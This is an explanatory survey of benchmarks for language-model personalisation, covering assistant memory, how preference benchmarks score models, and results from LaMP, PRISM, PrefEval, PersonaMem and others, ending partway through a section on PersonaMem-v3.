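# Benchmarks for language model personalisation and how well they capture realistic, changing user preferences

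## What a personalisation benchmark measures

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Their users do not all want the same kind of answer, and personalisation means adapting the answer to the particular user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as allowing the same task to produce different outcomes for different users. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A personalisation benchmark tests whether a model can learn what a particular user wants and answer accordingly.

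A preference here is what a user would rather have in an answer or outcome, whether or not they have said so. Unstated preferences make testing hard because someone has to decide what the user wants before anyone can score the model's answer.

### Memory in deployed assistants

Chat assistants used to start every conversation with no information about the user. Memory systems changed this by storing facts from earlier conversations and supplying them to the model later. Dobson (2026) explains in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* that the application places selected summaries of earlier exchanges beside the current prompt, without changing the underlying model.

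OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this version relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and the saved facts tended to become outdated. From April 2025 a background process also drew on the user's chat history, and a more capable version followed in June 2026. Thurrott's report on that update quotes OpenAI's example of two conflicting memories, one that the user is training for a marathon and another that the user has sprained an ankle. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans and saves topics, including communication preferences, as the user chats. In February 2026, Google began extending Gemini's use of past chats to free users outside Europe (9to5Google, 2026).

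The companies test these systems themselves. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures, in which adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, and accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. In OpenAI's example of a preference test, a vegetarian asks for help with meals, and few people would dispute that the system should suggest vegetarian dishes.

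Giving a model information about a user can produce an answer the user likes less, and a test of recall alone would miss this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. When it was instructed to bring in personal context wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memory in 34.6% and the answer without it in 49.3%. These percentages do not estimate how often memory hurts in everyday use, because the researchers selected pairs in which memory made a large difference to the answer.

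### The four parts of a benchmark

Every personalisation benchmark has a record of the user, a new request, a standard for the right answer, and a scoring method. The record can be a written description, a list of past ratings or months of conversation. The best answer to the request should depend on who is asking; otherwise a model can do well without knowing anything about the user. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of standard in use, including the option a user selected, a reference answer, and the output of a reward model, which is a model trained to predict people's ratings.

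Scoring is simple when the model picks from a list. Free-text answers are often scored by an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human grader. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) combines a judge that grades how well an answer uses the relevant preferences with hard checks that fail any answer relying on a preference that has expired or that the user has contradicted. Grading a personalised answer, like writing one, requires knowledge of the user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the apparent value of personalisation depends strongly on whether the evaluator has that knowledge. *PersEvalBench* (2026) found five LLM judges unreliable across 403 scenarios even when they had the user's full history.

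The scoring method can greatly affect how well models appear to personalise. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models in two ways on the same conversations. Where the evidence about a preference was ambiguous, the models picked a suitable reply from four candidates 82.4% of the time, but took a suitable approach only 36.9% of the time when writing their own replies. Guessing would have scored 50% on the multiple-choice version, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the first alone would give a much more favourable impression of the models.

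### Notation

The parts can be written compactly in the notation of Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, a test of preferences that change over time:

- u_t is the user's state at time t, meaning everything about what the user wants at that point.
- H_t is the history up to time t: past conversations, ratings, or whatever else the record holds.
- x is the new request, together with the situation in which the user makes it.
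- r is a response.
- R(x, r; u_t) is the user's reward, a number for how well response r to request x suits a user in state u_t.

The model receives H_t and the words of the request, but not u_t. It has to infer from the history whichever part of u_t matters for this request, then produce a response with a high R.

Benchmark builders usually cannot observe u_t either, so they replace R with an answer key and score a model by how often it agrees with the key. How much we can learn about users from this score depends on whether the key ranks answers as R would.

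### Stated, implicit, contextual and changing preferences

In an invented example, a user named Ana tells her assistant in January that she likes long answers that explore a question from several sides. At her job in a hospital purchasing office, she wants short ones. She never says this, but she responds to long answers there with "so which one?" In June she moves to a health policy institute, where she has to learn a new subject every few weeks, and she starts wanting long answers at work too. She tells the assistant about the new job but not about the change in her preference.

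Ana's liking for long answers is a stated preference. Her wish for brevity at the office is an implicit preference, one the user never states and the assistant must infer from what the user says or does. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction. They add that preferences about tone and style of reasoning are often stable across tasks, while preferences about topics vary more with context. Style preferences can also vary with context, as Ana's do.

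To state the other distinctions, let D_t(x) = R(x, r_long; u_t) − R(x, r_short; u_t), where r_long and r_short are a long and a short answer to the same request. D_t(x) is positive when Ana would prefer the long answer.

A preference is **fixed** when D has the same sign at all times for every request of the relevant kind. Ana's preference for long answers at home is fixed over the whole year.

A preference is **contextual** when the sign of D depends on x while u_t stays the same. In March, D is positive for a question Ana asks at home and negative for one she asks at the office, although u_t is the same for both.

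A **preference change** is a lasting shift in what a user wants for the same kind of request in the same kind of situation. For questions at work, D is negative in March but positive in July and afterwards. Her wish for short answers at work is now a superseded preference, one she no longer holds.

Where designers put the context is partly a matter of convention, but it is important that they include it somewhere. Shen and colleagues put it in the state. Each session has its own preference state, drawn from the user's broader interests, so that a coding question calls for a direct answer and an open-ended everyday question for a broader one. If designers leave the situation out of x, Ana appears to change her mind every time she moves between home and office. *PairPref* (2026) has annotators judge separately whether a preference applies to the current situation and whether it still holds.

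Uncertainty is a property of the evidence in H_t, so it can arise even when u_t does not change. Dey and colleagues classify the evidence for a preference as established, uncertain or revised. They asked people in five languages to choose among assistant replies. People chose a reply that acted directly on the remembered preference 90.4% of the time when the evidence was established, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they mostly chose replies that asked a question, checked the old preference or hedged. So just after Ana mentions her new job, the best response may well be to ask her what she prefers.

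### Noise in what people report

People also answer inconsistently when their preferences haven't changed. Shen and colleagues describe this with the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice. Given a long and a short answer, the model sets the probability that the user picks the long one at 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D measures the user's preference for the long answer over the short one. At D = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either, and the further D is from zero, the more reliably the user picks the same one.

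In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of them (73.9% where the first choice had been strong, 58.6% where it had been slight). The sample is small, so these figures give only a rough sense of how often choices repeat. A rate of 68% is possible even if nobody's preferences changed. A person who picks the favoured answer four times in five, independently each time, will repeat the earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

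Two measurements are therefore not enough to distinguish noise from lasting change, but a third helps. If a person's first two answers differ because of a lasting change, the third should tend to match the second, whereas under noise of this simple kind it is equally likely to match either.

Some of the inconsistency reflects the lack of a settled preference rather than random variation around one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from non-attitudes, where people have no preference but answer to satisfy the task, and from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. It also identifies measurement artefacts, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating questions can expose a non-attitude, which in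 the notation is a D near zero, but not a difference in interpretation, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently.

### Three ways to simplify the user

Since nobody can write down u_t in full, designers replace it with something simpler. Three replacements are common.

A ranking task has the model order or choose among given items or answers, and scores it on agreement with a recorded choice. That choice is noisy and shows only which of the displayed options the user picked on one occasion. Shen and colleagues note that the chosen answer in their own data is only the preferred one among those displayed, not an absolute standard. Suppose that in March, at work, Ana sees a long and a short reply about suppliers and picks the short one. The record ranks short above long for that request, but doesn't show whether she would have preferred a small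 table to either. Designers who use a ranking task nonetheless assume that the choice revealed the part of u_t that matters, and that this part is the same at the time of the test.

A preference tag is a short preset label or sentence, such as "prefers long, exploratory answers", that a benchmark treats as true of a user. A user profile is the full set of facts and tags assigned to one user. In benchmarks that use tags, u_t is this profile and R is how closely an answer matches it. A tag holds for every x and every t unless it carries a condition or a date. If Ana's statement in January becomes a tag with no condition or date, a short answer at the office in March counts as a mistake.

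A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a user, usually from a written profile. It can hold the conversations that make up H_t and rate the answers. The designers wrote the profile, so they know what they put into u_t, which is impossible in a study of real people. But they assume that the model behaves as a person in that state would, and that the profile changes the way people do. If the profile has Ana changing jobs in June, the simulated Ana will prefer long answers at work in July only if the profile states this preference or the model happens to produce it. Another person in the same new job might still prefer short answers.

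The table sets Ana's preferences beside the answer key that each method would produce.

| Time and place | What Ana wants | Ranking task, from her March choice at work | Tag, from her January statement | Simulated user, from a profile with both preferences and the new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, at home | Long | No record | Long | Long |
| March, at work | Short | Short | Long | Short |
| July, at home | Long | No record | Long | Long |
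| July, at work | Long | Short, if designers reuse the old choice | Long | Depends on what the profile's author thought a new job does |

The tag happens to be right about work in July. A model that had ignored everything since January would get full marks on that case. In March, a model would have lost marks for correctly learning Ana's office habits.

Designers can combine the three. Dey and colleagues start from 250 written personas with assigned preferences and have a simulated user hold conversations over 10 to 14 sessions. In one version of the test, the model then chooses from four candidate replies.

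### What real logs leave out

An interaction log is a record of real people's conversations with, or actions in, a deployed system. Some large logs are public, such as WildChat, which holds about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users and requests in a log are real rather than invented, but the log contains only the history H_t and not the user's state u_t. Li and colleagues point out that one history can fit several different sequences of user states, so the log alone is not enough to determine which answer is correct.

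Suppose Ana's exchanges at work get shorter again in August. She may have changed her mind, be asking simpler questions that month, or be tired. Or the company may have updated the assistant and made its answers shorter, in which case the log reflects the software more than it reflects Ana. A log also contains only the replies the assistant gave, so it doesn't show how Ana would have valued different ones. If she disliked a reply, she may have just closed the window without saying so.

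Turning a log into a test requires adding the missing state. Users can add it by rating answers, but their ratings are noisy, as described above. Annotators or a language model can add it by reading the conversations and writing down what each user seems to want. This again produces a preference tag, but one based on a real person's words.

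## Benchmarks that ask a model to rank or choose

The easiest answer key to use is a choice that somebody has already made. The designers of a ranking task don't have to describe what the user wants, and a short program can check whether the model's answer matches the choice. Researchers have taken such choices from citation lists, shop reviews and side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers.

### LaMP and what followed it

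*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has seven tasks built from records of what people had written or done. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the model has to pick which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a person gave a film, or how many stars a customer gave with a review. In the other four, the model writes a news headline, a title for a research paper, an email subject line or a tweet, and a program measures how many words the result shares with what the person wrote.

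Each test case comes with the person's history, such as the researcher's earlier papers or the customer's earlier reviews. These histories are long (about 188 reviews per customer on average), so a search program picks out the entries that look most relevant to the new request and puts them in the model's prompt. Salemi and colleagues split the data in two ways. One tests the model on people who don't appear in the training data, and the other uses a person's older items as the history and the newest ones as the test.

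With off-the-shelf models, the history helped on every task except the tweet task. On the citation task, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-3.5 scored 54.1% without the history and 69.5% with it. In the version ordered by date, a small fine-tuned model scored almost the same whether the search program picked a researcher's most recent paper (69.1%) or the one closest in meaning to the new paper (68.8%).

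Salemi and colleagues doubted that some of the tasks were realistic. Researchers rarely choose between just two papers, and a review usually comes with a star rating, so a model doesn't need to predict it. In the citation task, the wrong answer is normally a paper that one of the researcher's co-authors cited and the researcher didn't. This keeps it close to the researcher's field, but the researcher may never have come across it, so the missing citation doesn't show that they rejected it. The writing tasks test whether a model can imitate a person, but people don't always want imitation. For example, a journalist who writes dull headlines might want help improving them.

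Researchers still use parts of LaMP. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) includes three of its writing tasks. It also includes a successor, LaMP-QA, in which the model writes long answers that are scored on criteria drawn from the user's own account. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) keeps the user's past writing but drops the single reference answer, because the user may not have written their own version for a new request.

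### Choosing between chatbot answers

To study preferences between whole answers, researchers need several good answers to the same prompt. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong models answer each one, so that differences between the answers would be more a matter of taste than of quality. They then simulated the users, though without asking a language model to play anyone. They took ten reward models and gave each simulated user i a set of weights:

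R_i(x, r) = w_i1·RM_1(x, r) + w_i2·RM_2(x, r) + … + w_i10·RM_10(x, r)

RM_1 to RM_10 are the scores that the ten reward models give to answer r. A user with most of the weight on a reward model that favours long answers will usually prefer long answers. The researchers can create as many users as they want by drawing the weights at random. In the notation of the previous section, u_t is the list of weights and R is known exactly, so the researchers can score new answers as well as the original eight. Each user's weights stay the same over time, and Zollo and colleagues leave shifting preferences to future work.

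These users disagree with one another more than role-played ones do. A majority of the simulated users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues had a reward model score answers on behalf of 500 written personas, the figure was close to 90%. They also had their users answer opinion-survey questions, and the spread of answers scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to the US public's, higher than any of the language models in the original survey study. But this score compares populations, so a simulated population could match the public's split on every question without any member of it resembling a real person.

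*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 real people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. After the opening message, a participant saw up to four answers from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two answers at each turn. Participants also said beforehand what they valued in an assistant and afterwards rated possible reasons for their choice, but these two sets of responses correlated only weakly.

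Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on PRISM, so it can show how a person's choices vary between topics, but not whether their preferences shift over months. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so Ana's preference for long answers would hardly have shown up.

### Learning from one choice at a time

Shen and colleagues turned PRISM into an online test. At each turn, a method uses only earlier choices to predict which answer the user will pick, then updates on the actual pick.

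Their own method, HyperTrace, keeps five guesses about the user in plain language and reweights them after each choice:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the choice if the guess is true

Suppose two guesses about a user, "wants brevity" and "wants detail", start with equal weight, and the user picks a short answer. If that pick had a probability of 0.8 under the first guess and 0.4 under the second, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. A language model estimates how much each kind of user would value each answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these values into probabilities of picking each answer.

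The test also scores answers that the model writes itself. The answer a user chose was only the best of those shown, so Shen and colleagues score a new answer by its similarity to the chosen one minus its similarity to the closest rejected one. An LLM judge rates similarity from 0 to 5. After 20 turns, HyperTrace scored 0.07, so its answers were only slightly closer to the chosen answers than to the closest rejected ones.

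After 20 turns, HyperTrace predicted users' choices with 61.4% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the next best method, which keeps a running summary of the user's preferences. The 50 test users supplied 1,206 turns in all, so each figure rests on at most about 200 choices and has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. HyperTrace's accuracy had risen 22 points since the first turn, but this may partly reflect PRISM's format, because the first turn offers up to four answers and later turns offer only two, which makes guessing easier. Comparing methods on the same turns avoids this problem.

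HyperTrace skipped 49% of turns because they seemed to give no evidence about the user's preferences. Some were greetings, and in others one answer was better regardless of those preferences. When Shen and colleagues removed this filter, accuracy fell to 50.5%. If the filter is accurate, about half of the choices in a dataset built to capture individual preferences reveal little about them.

Other benchmarks also ask a model to choose, but they use different records. For example, PersonaMem uses multiple-choice replies for invented users, and *UXBench Pro* uses pairs of answers from a live service.

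### Why rating errors can mislead

Star ratings seem to provide more information for scoring, because researchers can measure how far each prediction is from the true rating. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these errors. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to 1,000 records from Amazon reviews of books, clothing, kitchenware and electronics. It compares published language-model methods with two crude predictors, the user's average past rating and the item's average rating. The averages did best, although neither contains any information about whether a particular item suits a particular user.

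To see how that can happen, split user u's rating of item i into parts:

y_ui = m + b_u + q_i + p_ui + e_ui

Here m is the overall average, b_u is how generously the user rates, q_i is how good the item is, p_ui is how well it suits this user, and e_ui is noise. Personalisation concerns p_ui. If users differ a lot in generosity, or items differ a lot in quality, a predictor can leave out p_ui and still predict most ratings closely. A model that estimates p_ui from a handful of reviews introduces errors in doing so.

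Suppose Ana's past ratings average 4.5 stars and another customer, Ben, averages 2.5. Both buy the same novel and the same cookbook. Predictor A always predicts the customer's own average. Predictor B captures their tastes but always predicts one star too few.

| Customer and item | True rating | Predictor A | A's error | Predictor B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, novel | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
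| Ana, cookbook | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, novel | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, cookbook | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Predictor B correctly predicts that Ana prefers the novel and Ben the cookbook, while the ratings from predictor A don't show which book either customer prefers. Yet A looks twice as good by MAE and RMSE, which are both 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B.

Tan and colleagues built PerRecBench to remove each user's generosity (b_u) and each item's quality (q_i) from the score. They subtract a user's average rating from the user's rating of an item to get a relative rating, which takes out generosity. They then compare only people who bought the same item at around the same time, so item quality doesn't vary within the group. The model sees each person's history and ranks the people by how much they liked the item.

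For the novel, Ana's relative rating is 5 − 4.5 = +0.5 and Ben's is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so Ana should come first. Predictor A gives both zero, so it can't rank them. Predictor B gives Ana −0.5 and Ben −1.5, which is the right order.

The score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Guessing scores about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Tan and colleagues tested 19 models on 600 groups of two to four people, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put about 59% of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties. All 19 models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

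The researchers also computed both kinds of score for many versions of the prompt, varying the number of past reviews and worked examples. MAE and RMSE correlated only weakly with Kendall's tau. One published prompt did moderately well on the error measures but ranked people worse than chance every time.

Subtracting each person's average rating doesn't completely remove rating habits, because the scale stops at five stars. Someone who averages 4.8 can't have a relative rating above 0.2, whereas someone who averages 3 can reach 2. For a popular item, a model might therefore do better than chance just by ranking the harshest raters first.

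### Ranking chatbots for individual users

The previous section used the Bradley–Terry model for Ana's choice between a long and a short answer. It can also rank whole chatbots. Give each chatbot m a strength β_m, a positive number. The probability that a user prefers chatbot a to chatbot b is then

P(a over b) = β_a / (β_a + β_b)

If a has strength β_a = 3 and b has strength β_b = 2, the user picks a 60% of the time. This probability comes from the earlier formula, 1/(1 + e^(−D)), with D = ln β_a − ln β_b. Researchers estimate the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

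Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site combines all the votes into a single ranking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) instead computes separate rankings for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. It ranks the models twice for each user, once with Bradley–Terry and once with Elo, a rating system from chess. Under Elo, all models start with the same rating, and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner. Less expected results move more points, up to a maximum of 32 per vote.

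Gârbacea and colleagues then correlated each user's ranking with the overall ranking, counting only the models that the user had judged. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.10) with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 (0.39 to 0.48) with Elo. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users, and suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual differences that Elo averages out.

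The small number of votes may explain much of this. The analysis covers 20 models, so a user with 25 votes sees each of them two or three times on average. If all users had identical preferences and picked model a over model b 60% of the time, a user who compared the two three times would still vote for b at least twice with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35. About a third of users would therefore appear to prefer b, despite having the same preferences as everyone else. Bradley–Terry estimates are especially fragile with so few votes, because a model that has won all its votes has no finite best-fitting strength. Elo limits how far a few votes can move a rating.

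The Elo result suggests that noise matters a lot. Both methods used the same votes, and each user's Elo ratings start equal, so nothing in the method pulls them towards other people's ranking. The correlation of 0.43 under Elo therefore means that the votes contain agreement the Bradley–Terry rankings missed. Only 9.6% of individual users' Bradley–Terry correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Unrelated tastes could explain this, but so could very noisy rankings. Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of the top ten models in PRISM. To separate noise from taste, researchers could split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other better than they agree with everyone else's votes.

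Users also ask about different things. In PRISM, the model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Two people with the same tastes could therefore favour different models because one asks about politics and the other about recipes. Gârbacea and colleagues could partly predict a user's Elo ratings from the topics and style of their questions, with an error of 0.450, compared with 0.688 for predicting the average ratings. However, they tested the predictor on 18 users and chose its design using the same 18, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

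### When the model ranks by the request alone

A model can also do well on a ranking task by matching the request and ignoring the user. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PMRecBench*, published in November, designed the list of options to expose this. They wrote 510 requests for clothing or films that combine words and pictures, such as a request for clothes with the pattern in a photo. Each comes with a real user's rating history. The model ranks 30 items:

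- one target, which fits the request and which the user later rated highly
- five items that the user rated highly but that don't fit the request
- five items that fit the request but that the user disliked or never rated
- 19 random items.

One score measures whether the model understood the request, based on how often it ranks the target above the first group of five. The other measures whether it followed the user's preferences, based on how often it ranks the target above the second group. Guessing would score 50% on each. Four agents, all built on the open model Gemma-4-31B, scored 85–95% on understanding and 71–84% on preferences. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with only the user's history. Adding the request lowered the preference score by four to five points but improved the overall ranking.

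They also examined 125 cases in which a model failed to put the target first. In 20.8% of these, the model misread the request. In 58.4%, it understood the request but ranked items by the request alone, for example by picking the item that looked most like the photo. In more than half of those cases, the model could have looked up a prediction of the user's taste that favoured the target over its own pick.

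Some of these failures may be harmless. When a user had disliked fewer than five suitable items, Zhang and colleagues made up the difference with items the user had never rated. They excluded unrated items that resembled the user's past favourites much more closely than the target did, but the user might still have liked some of the items they included. Tan and colleagues avoid unrated items for this reason.

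### What a recorded choice leaves out

LaMP, PRISM, PerRecBench, PMRecBench and Chatbot Arena record choices that real people made about specific items. Scoring a model against those choices takes little effort, but the records have gaps.

Preference data covers only the options a person saw. If all four answers in a PRISM conversation refuse to discuss a question, the participant still rates one of them highest, and the dataset records that refusal as the preferred answer.

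A ranking usually doesn't record how strong a preference is. Slider ratings of 90 and 88 produce the same ranking as 90 and 20. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) counts a model as correct whenever it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, however small the difference. It also has only one query per user, so it can't test whether a preference carries over to the user's other requests.

A choice alone also doesn't show the reason for it. Ana picked the short reply about suppliers in March, perhaps because she liked its length or because it named a supplier she trusts. A model that learns the wrong reason will match the recorded choices but fail on the next request. PRISM includes participants' reasons and comments, but HyperTrace learns only from their choices.

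LaMP's second split uses dates to test whether a user's older behaviour predicts their newer behaviour, but a failed prediction alone doesn't show that the user's preferences changed.

### The case for controlled comparison

Zollo and colleagues accept that their simulated users are not faithful copies of people. They regard the kind of feedback PRISM collected as the gold standard, but say researchers can't collect it again each time they adjust a method. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos that drove progress in computer vision. They argue that methods that got better at telling 120 breeds of dog apart, an unrealistic task, also got better at realistic ones.

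Controlled tests also allow conclusions that ordinary logs can't support. Zhang and colleagues kept the history and the competing items the same, so they could attribute the fall in preference following to the request. In an ordinary log, each request comes with its own set of options, so the effect of the request would be mixed with the effect of the options.

The ImageNet comparison is imperfect because a weighted sum of reward models, unlike the breed of a dog in a photo, is not a fact about anyone. Whether progress carries over to real users therefore needs testing. Shen and colleagues provide a small test by running the same six methods on PRISM's real participants and PersonaMem-v2's invented users. The same three methods predicted choices best in both groups, in the same order. But when they scored how well each method's written summary of a user matched other evidence about that user,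 HyperTrace came first for the real participants and another method came first for the invented users.

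## Benchmarks built on written profiles and preference tags

Designers who use preference tags decide what the user wants, write conversations that reveal it, and test whether a model acts on it later. This gives them a definite answer key, whereas in a ranking task they have to infer the preference behind a recorded choice. However, the user is only as realistic as the designers make it.

### From a tag to a test

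Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, give the example of a user who dislikes jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Their benchmark, PrefEval, turns preferences like this into tests in five steps, and several later benchmarks follow a similar recipe:

1. The designers write a tag, such as "I don't like jazz".
2. They write a conversation in which the user reveals it.
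3. They add unrelated conversation, so that the model has to keep track of the preference.
4. They end with a question for which the usual answer would be wrong for this user. Most visitors to New Orleans would welcome a jazz club, so a model that ignores the user will probably suggest one.
5. They score the answer on whether it respects the tag.

Because of the fourth step, a model that ignores the user scores close to zero. A low score means the model answered much as it would have answered a stranger.

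### PrefEval

Zhao and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions with the help of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and filtered them by hand. The pairs cover 20 topics, including restaurants, fashion and work styles. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 test cases. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the choice form, the user accepts or rejects options that the assistant offers. In the persona form, the user talks about something else for four to eight turns and mentions the preference in passing, in a single sentence.

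The unrelated talk comes from a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and brings the history up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Because these conversations come from many different people, the combined history doesn't resemble any one person's.

The model either picks from four options or writes its own answer. Claude 3 Sonnet judges the written answers using four yes-or-no questions: whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and helps the user. The results together identify the type of error. An answer that violates the preference without acknowledging it suggests that the model overlooked it. An answer that states the preference correctly and then violates it shows that the model found the preference but didn't follow it.

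The best-known result is that accuracy fell below 10% after ten turns of unrelated conversation. This holds for most of the results on implicit preferences, where six models from 2024 or earlier scored 6–11%. For explicit preferences, the same models scored 62–80% when the question followed almost immediately and 10–17% after ten turns.

The lowest scores are hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions and found that 5% were wrong. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad answers, a model with a true accuracy of 2% would score about 7% (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05).

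Most of the drop at ten turns occurred because the models rarely used the earlier preference without a reminder, even though they could still retrieve it. When Zhao and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to take the earlier discussion into account, five of the six scored 85–99% on explicit preferences.

### How newer models score

Zhao and colleagues also tested more capable models on the restaurant questions, using explicit preferences. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the preference.

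| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 98 | 11 | 70 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 98 | 2 | 54 |
| o3 | 71 | 100 | 5 | 43 |

With only about 56 restaurant questions, these figures have margins of error of up to 13 points either way. Even so, the ten-turn result already no longer held for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. After 300 turns, every model still did badly without the reminder. All five models are now well behind the best, so the table is a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

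Researchers still use PrefEval, but in versions that differ greatly in difficulty. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) uses the four-option format with 50 turns of unrelated talk. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) has the model write its own answers, using conversations that contain only the turns establishing the preference. Because accuracy fell so far over ten turns in the original study, a PrefEval score means little unless the reader knows the format and the length of the history.

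### PersonaMem's changing users

PrefEval contains separate preferences that don't belong to a continuous user. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which gives each invented user a dated life story. The first version has 20 users and more than 180 conversation histories, the longest with 60 sessions and about a million tokens.

The profiles evolve in a limited way, through dated events that reverse some of a user's likes and dislikes and give a reason for the change. For example, a user who likes pizza discovers a gluten allergy and starts looking for other food. To create the initial preferences, the researchers told GPT-4o to list 20 hobbies for each topic, such as food or travel, and randomly make ten likes and ten dislikes. They asked for hobbies with broad appeal so that a dislike could plausibly become a like.

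PersonaMem's instructions for writing the conversations require the user to show the change of attitude and mention the reason for it. Ana, the invented user from the first section, told her assistant about her new job but not that she now liked long answers at work. A PersonaMem user would have mentioned both. Random assignment also makes the users less lifelike, since real people's tastes tend to go together, but it prevents a model from doing well just by guessing from someone's age or occupation.

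The model chooses among four replies, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant information about the user. The best of 15 models scored 52%, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, the models scored 72% when recalling why a preference had changed, 62% when recounting the sequence of changes, and 43% when recommending something that fitted the current preference. When the user wanted an entirely new idea, the models averaged 18%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that something about the wrong options made the models more likely to choose them.

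### Hidden preferences and stereotypes

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark to 1,000 users and more than 20,000 preferences, most of them implicit. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat. The OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, scored 37–48%. Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, made no significant difference, so the models seem to have struggled mainly with interpreting the clues rather than finding them.

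Models scored 48.9% on preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on ones that contradicted the stereotype. This suggests that the models relied partly on stereotypes. A benchmark whose profiles contain mostly stereotypical preferences will therefore overstate how well models learn about individuals.

Their accuracy was even lower, at 17.5%, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's, such as when a user pastes in a message that another person wrote. Accuracy was also lower for preferences that had changed (35.4%) than for stable ones (40.1%), but the uncertainty on the first figure is more than ten points, so the difference may not be real.

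GPT-5 generated the data for this version and did all the validation, and a version of GPT-5 judged the written answers. Jiang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, partly on rewards from the same judge. Its score on written answers rose to 56.0%, against 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. Some of that gain could come from learning to produce answers that the judge scores highly, but the small model also beat GPT-5-Chat on multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge, scoring 53.8% against 45.6%.

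### Outdated memories and excessive personalisation

*PersonaMem-v3*, published in August 2026, uses 200 user histories with over a million events, drawn from a Meta dataset of real likes, skips and other actions on social media. GPT-5.5 proposes up to three preferences that might explain an event, and the researchers keep those with enough support elsewhere in the history. Each supporting explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit.

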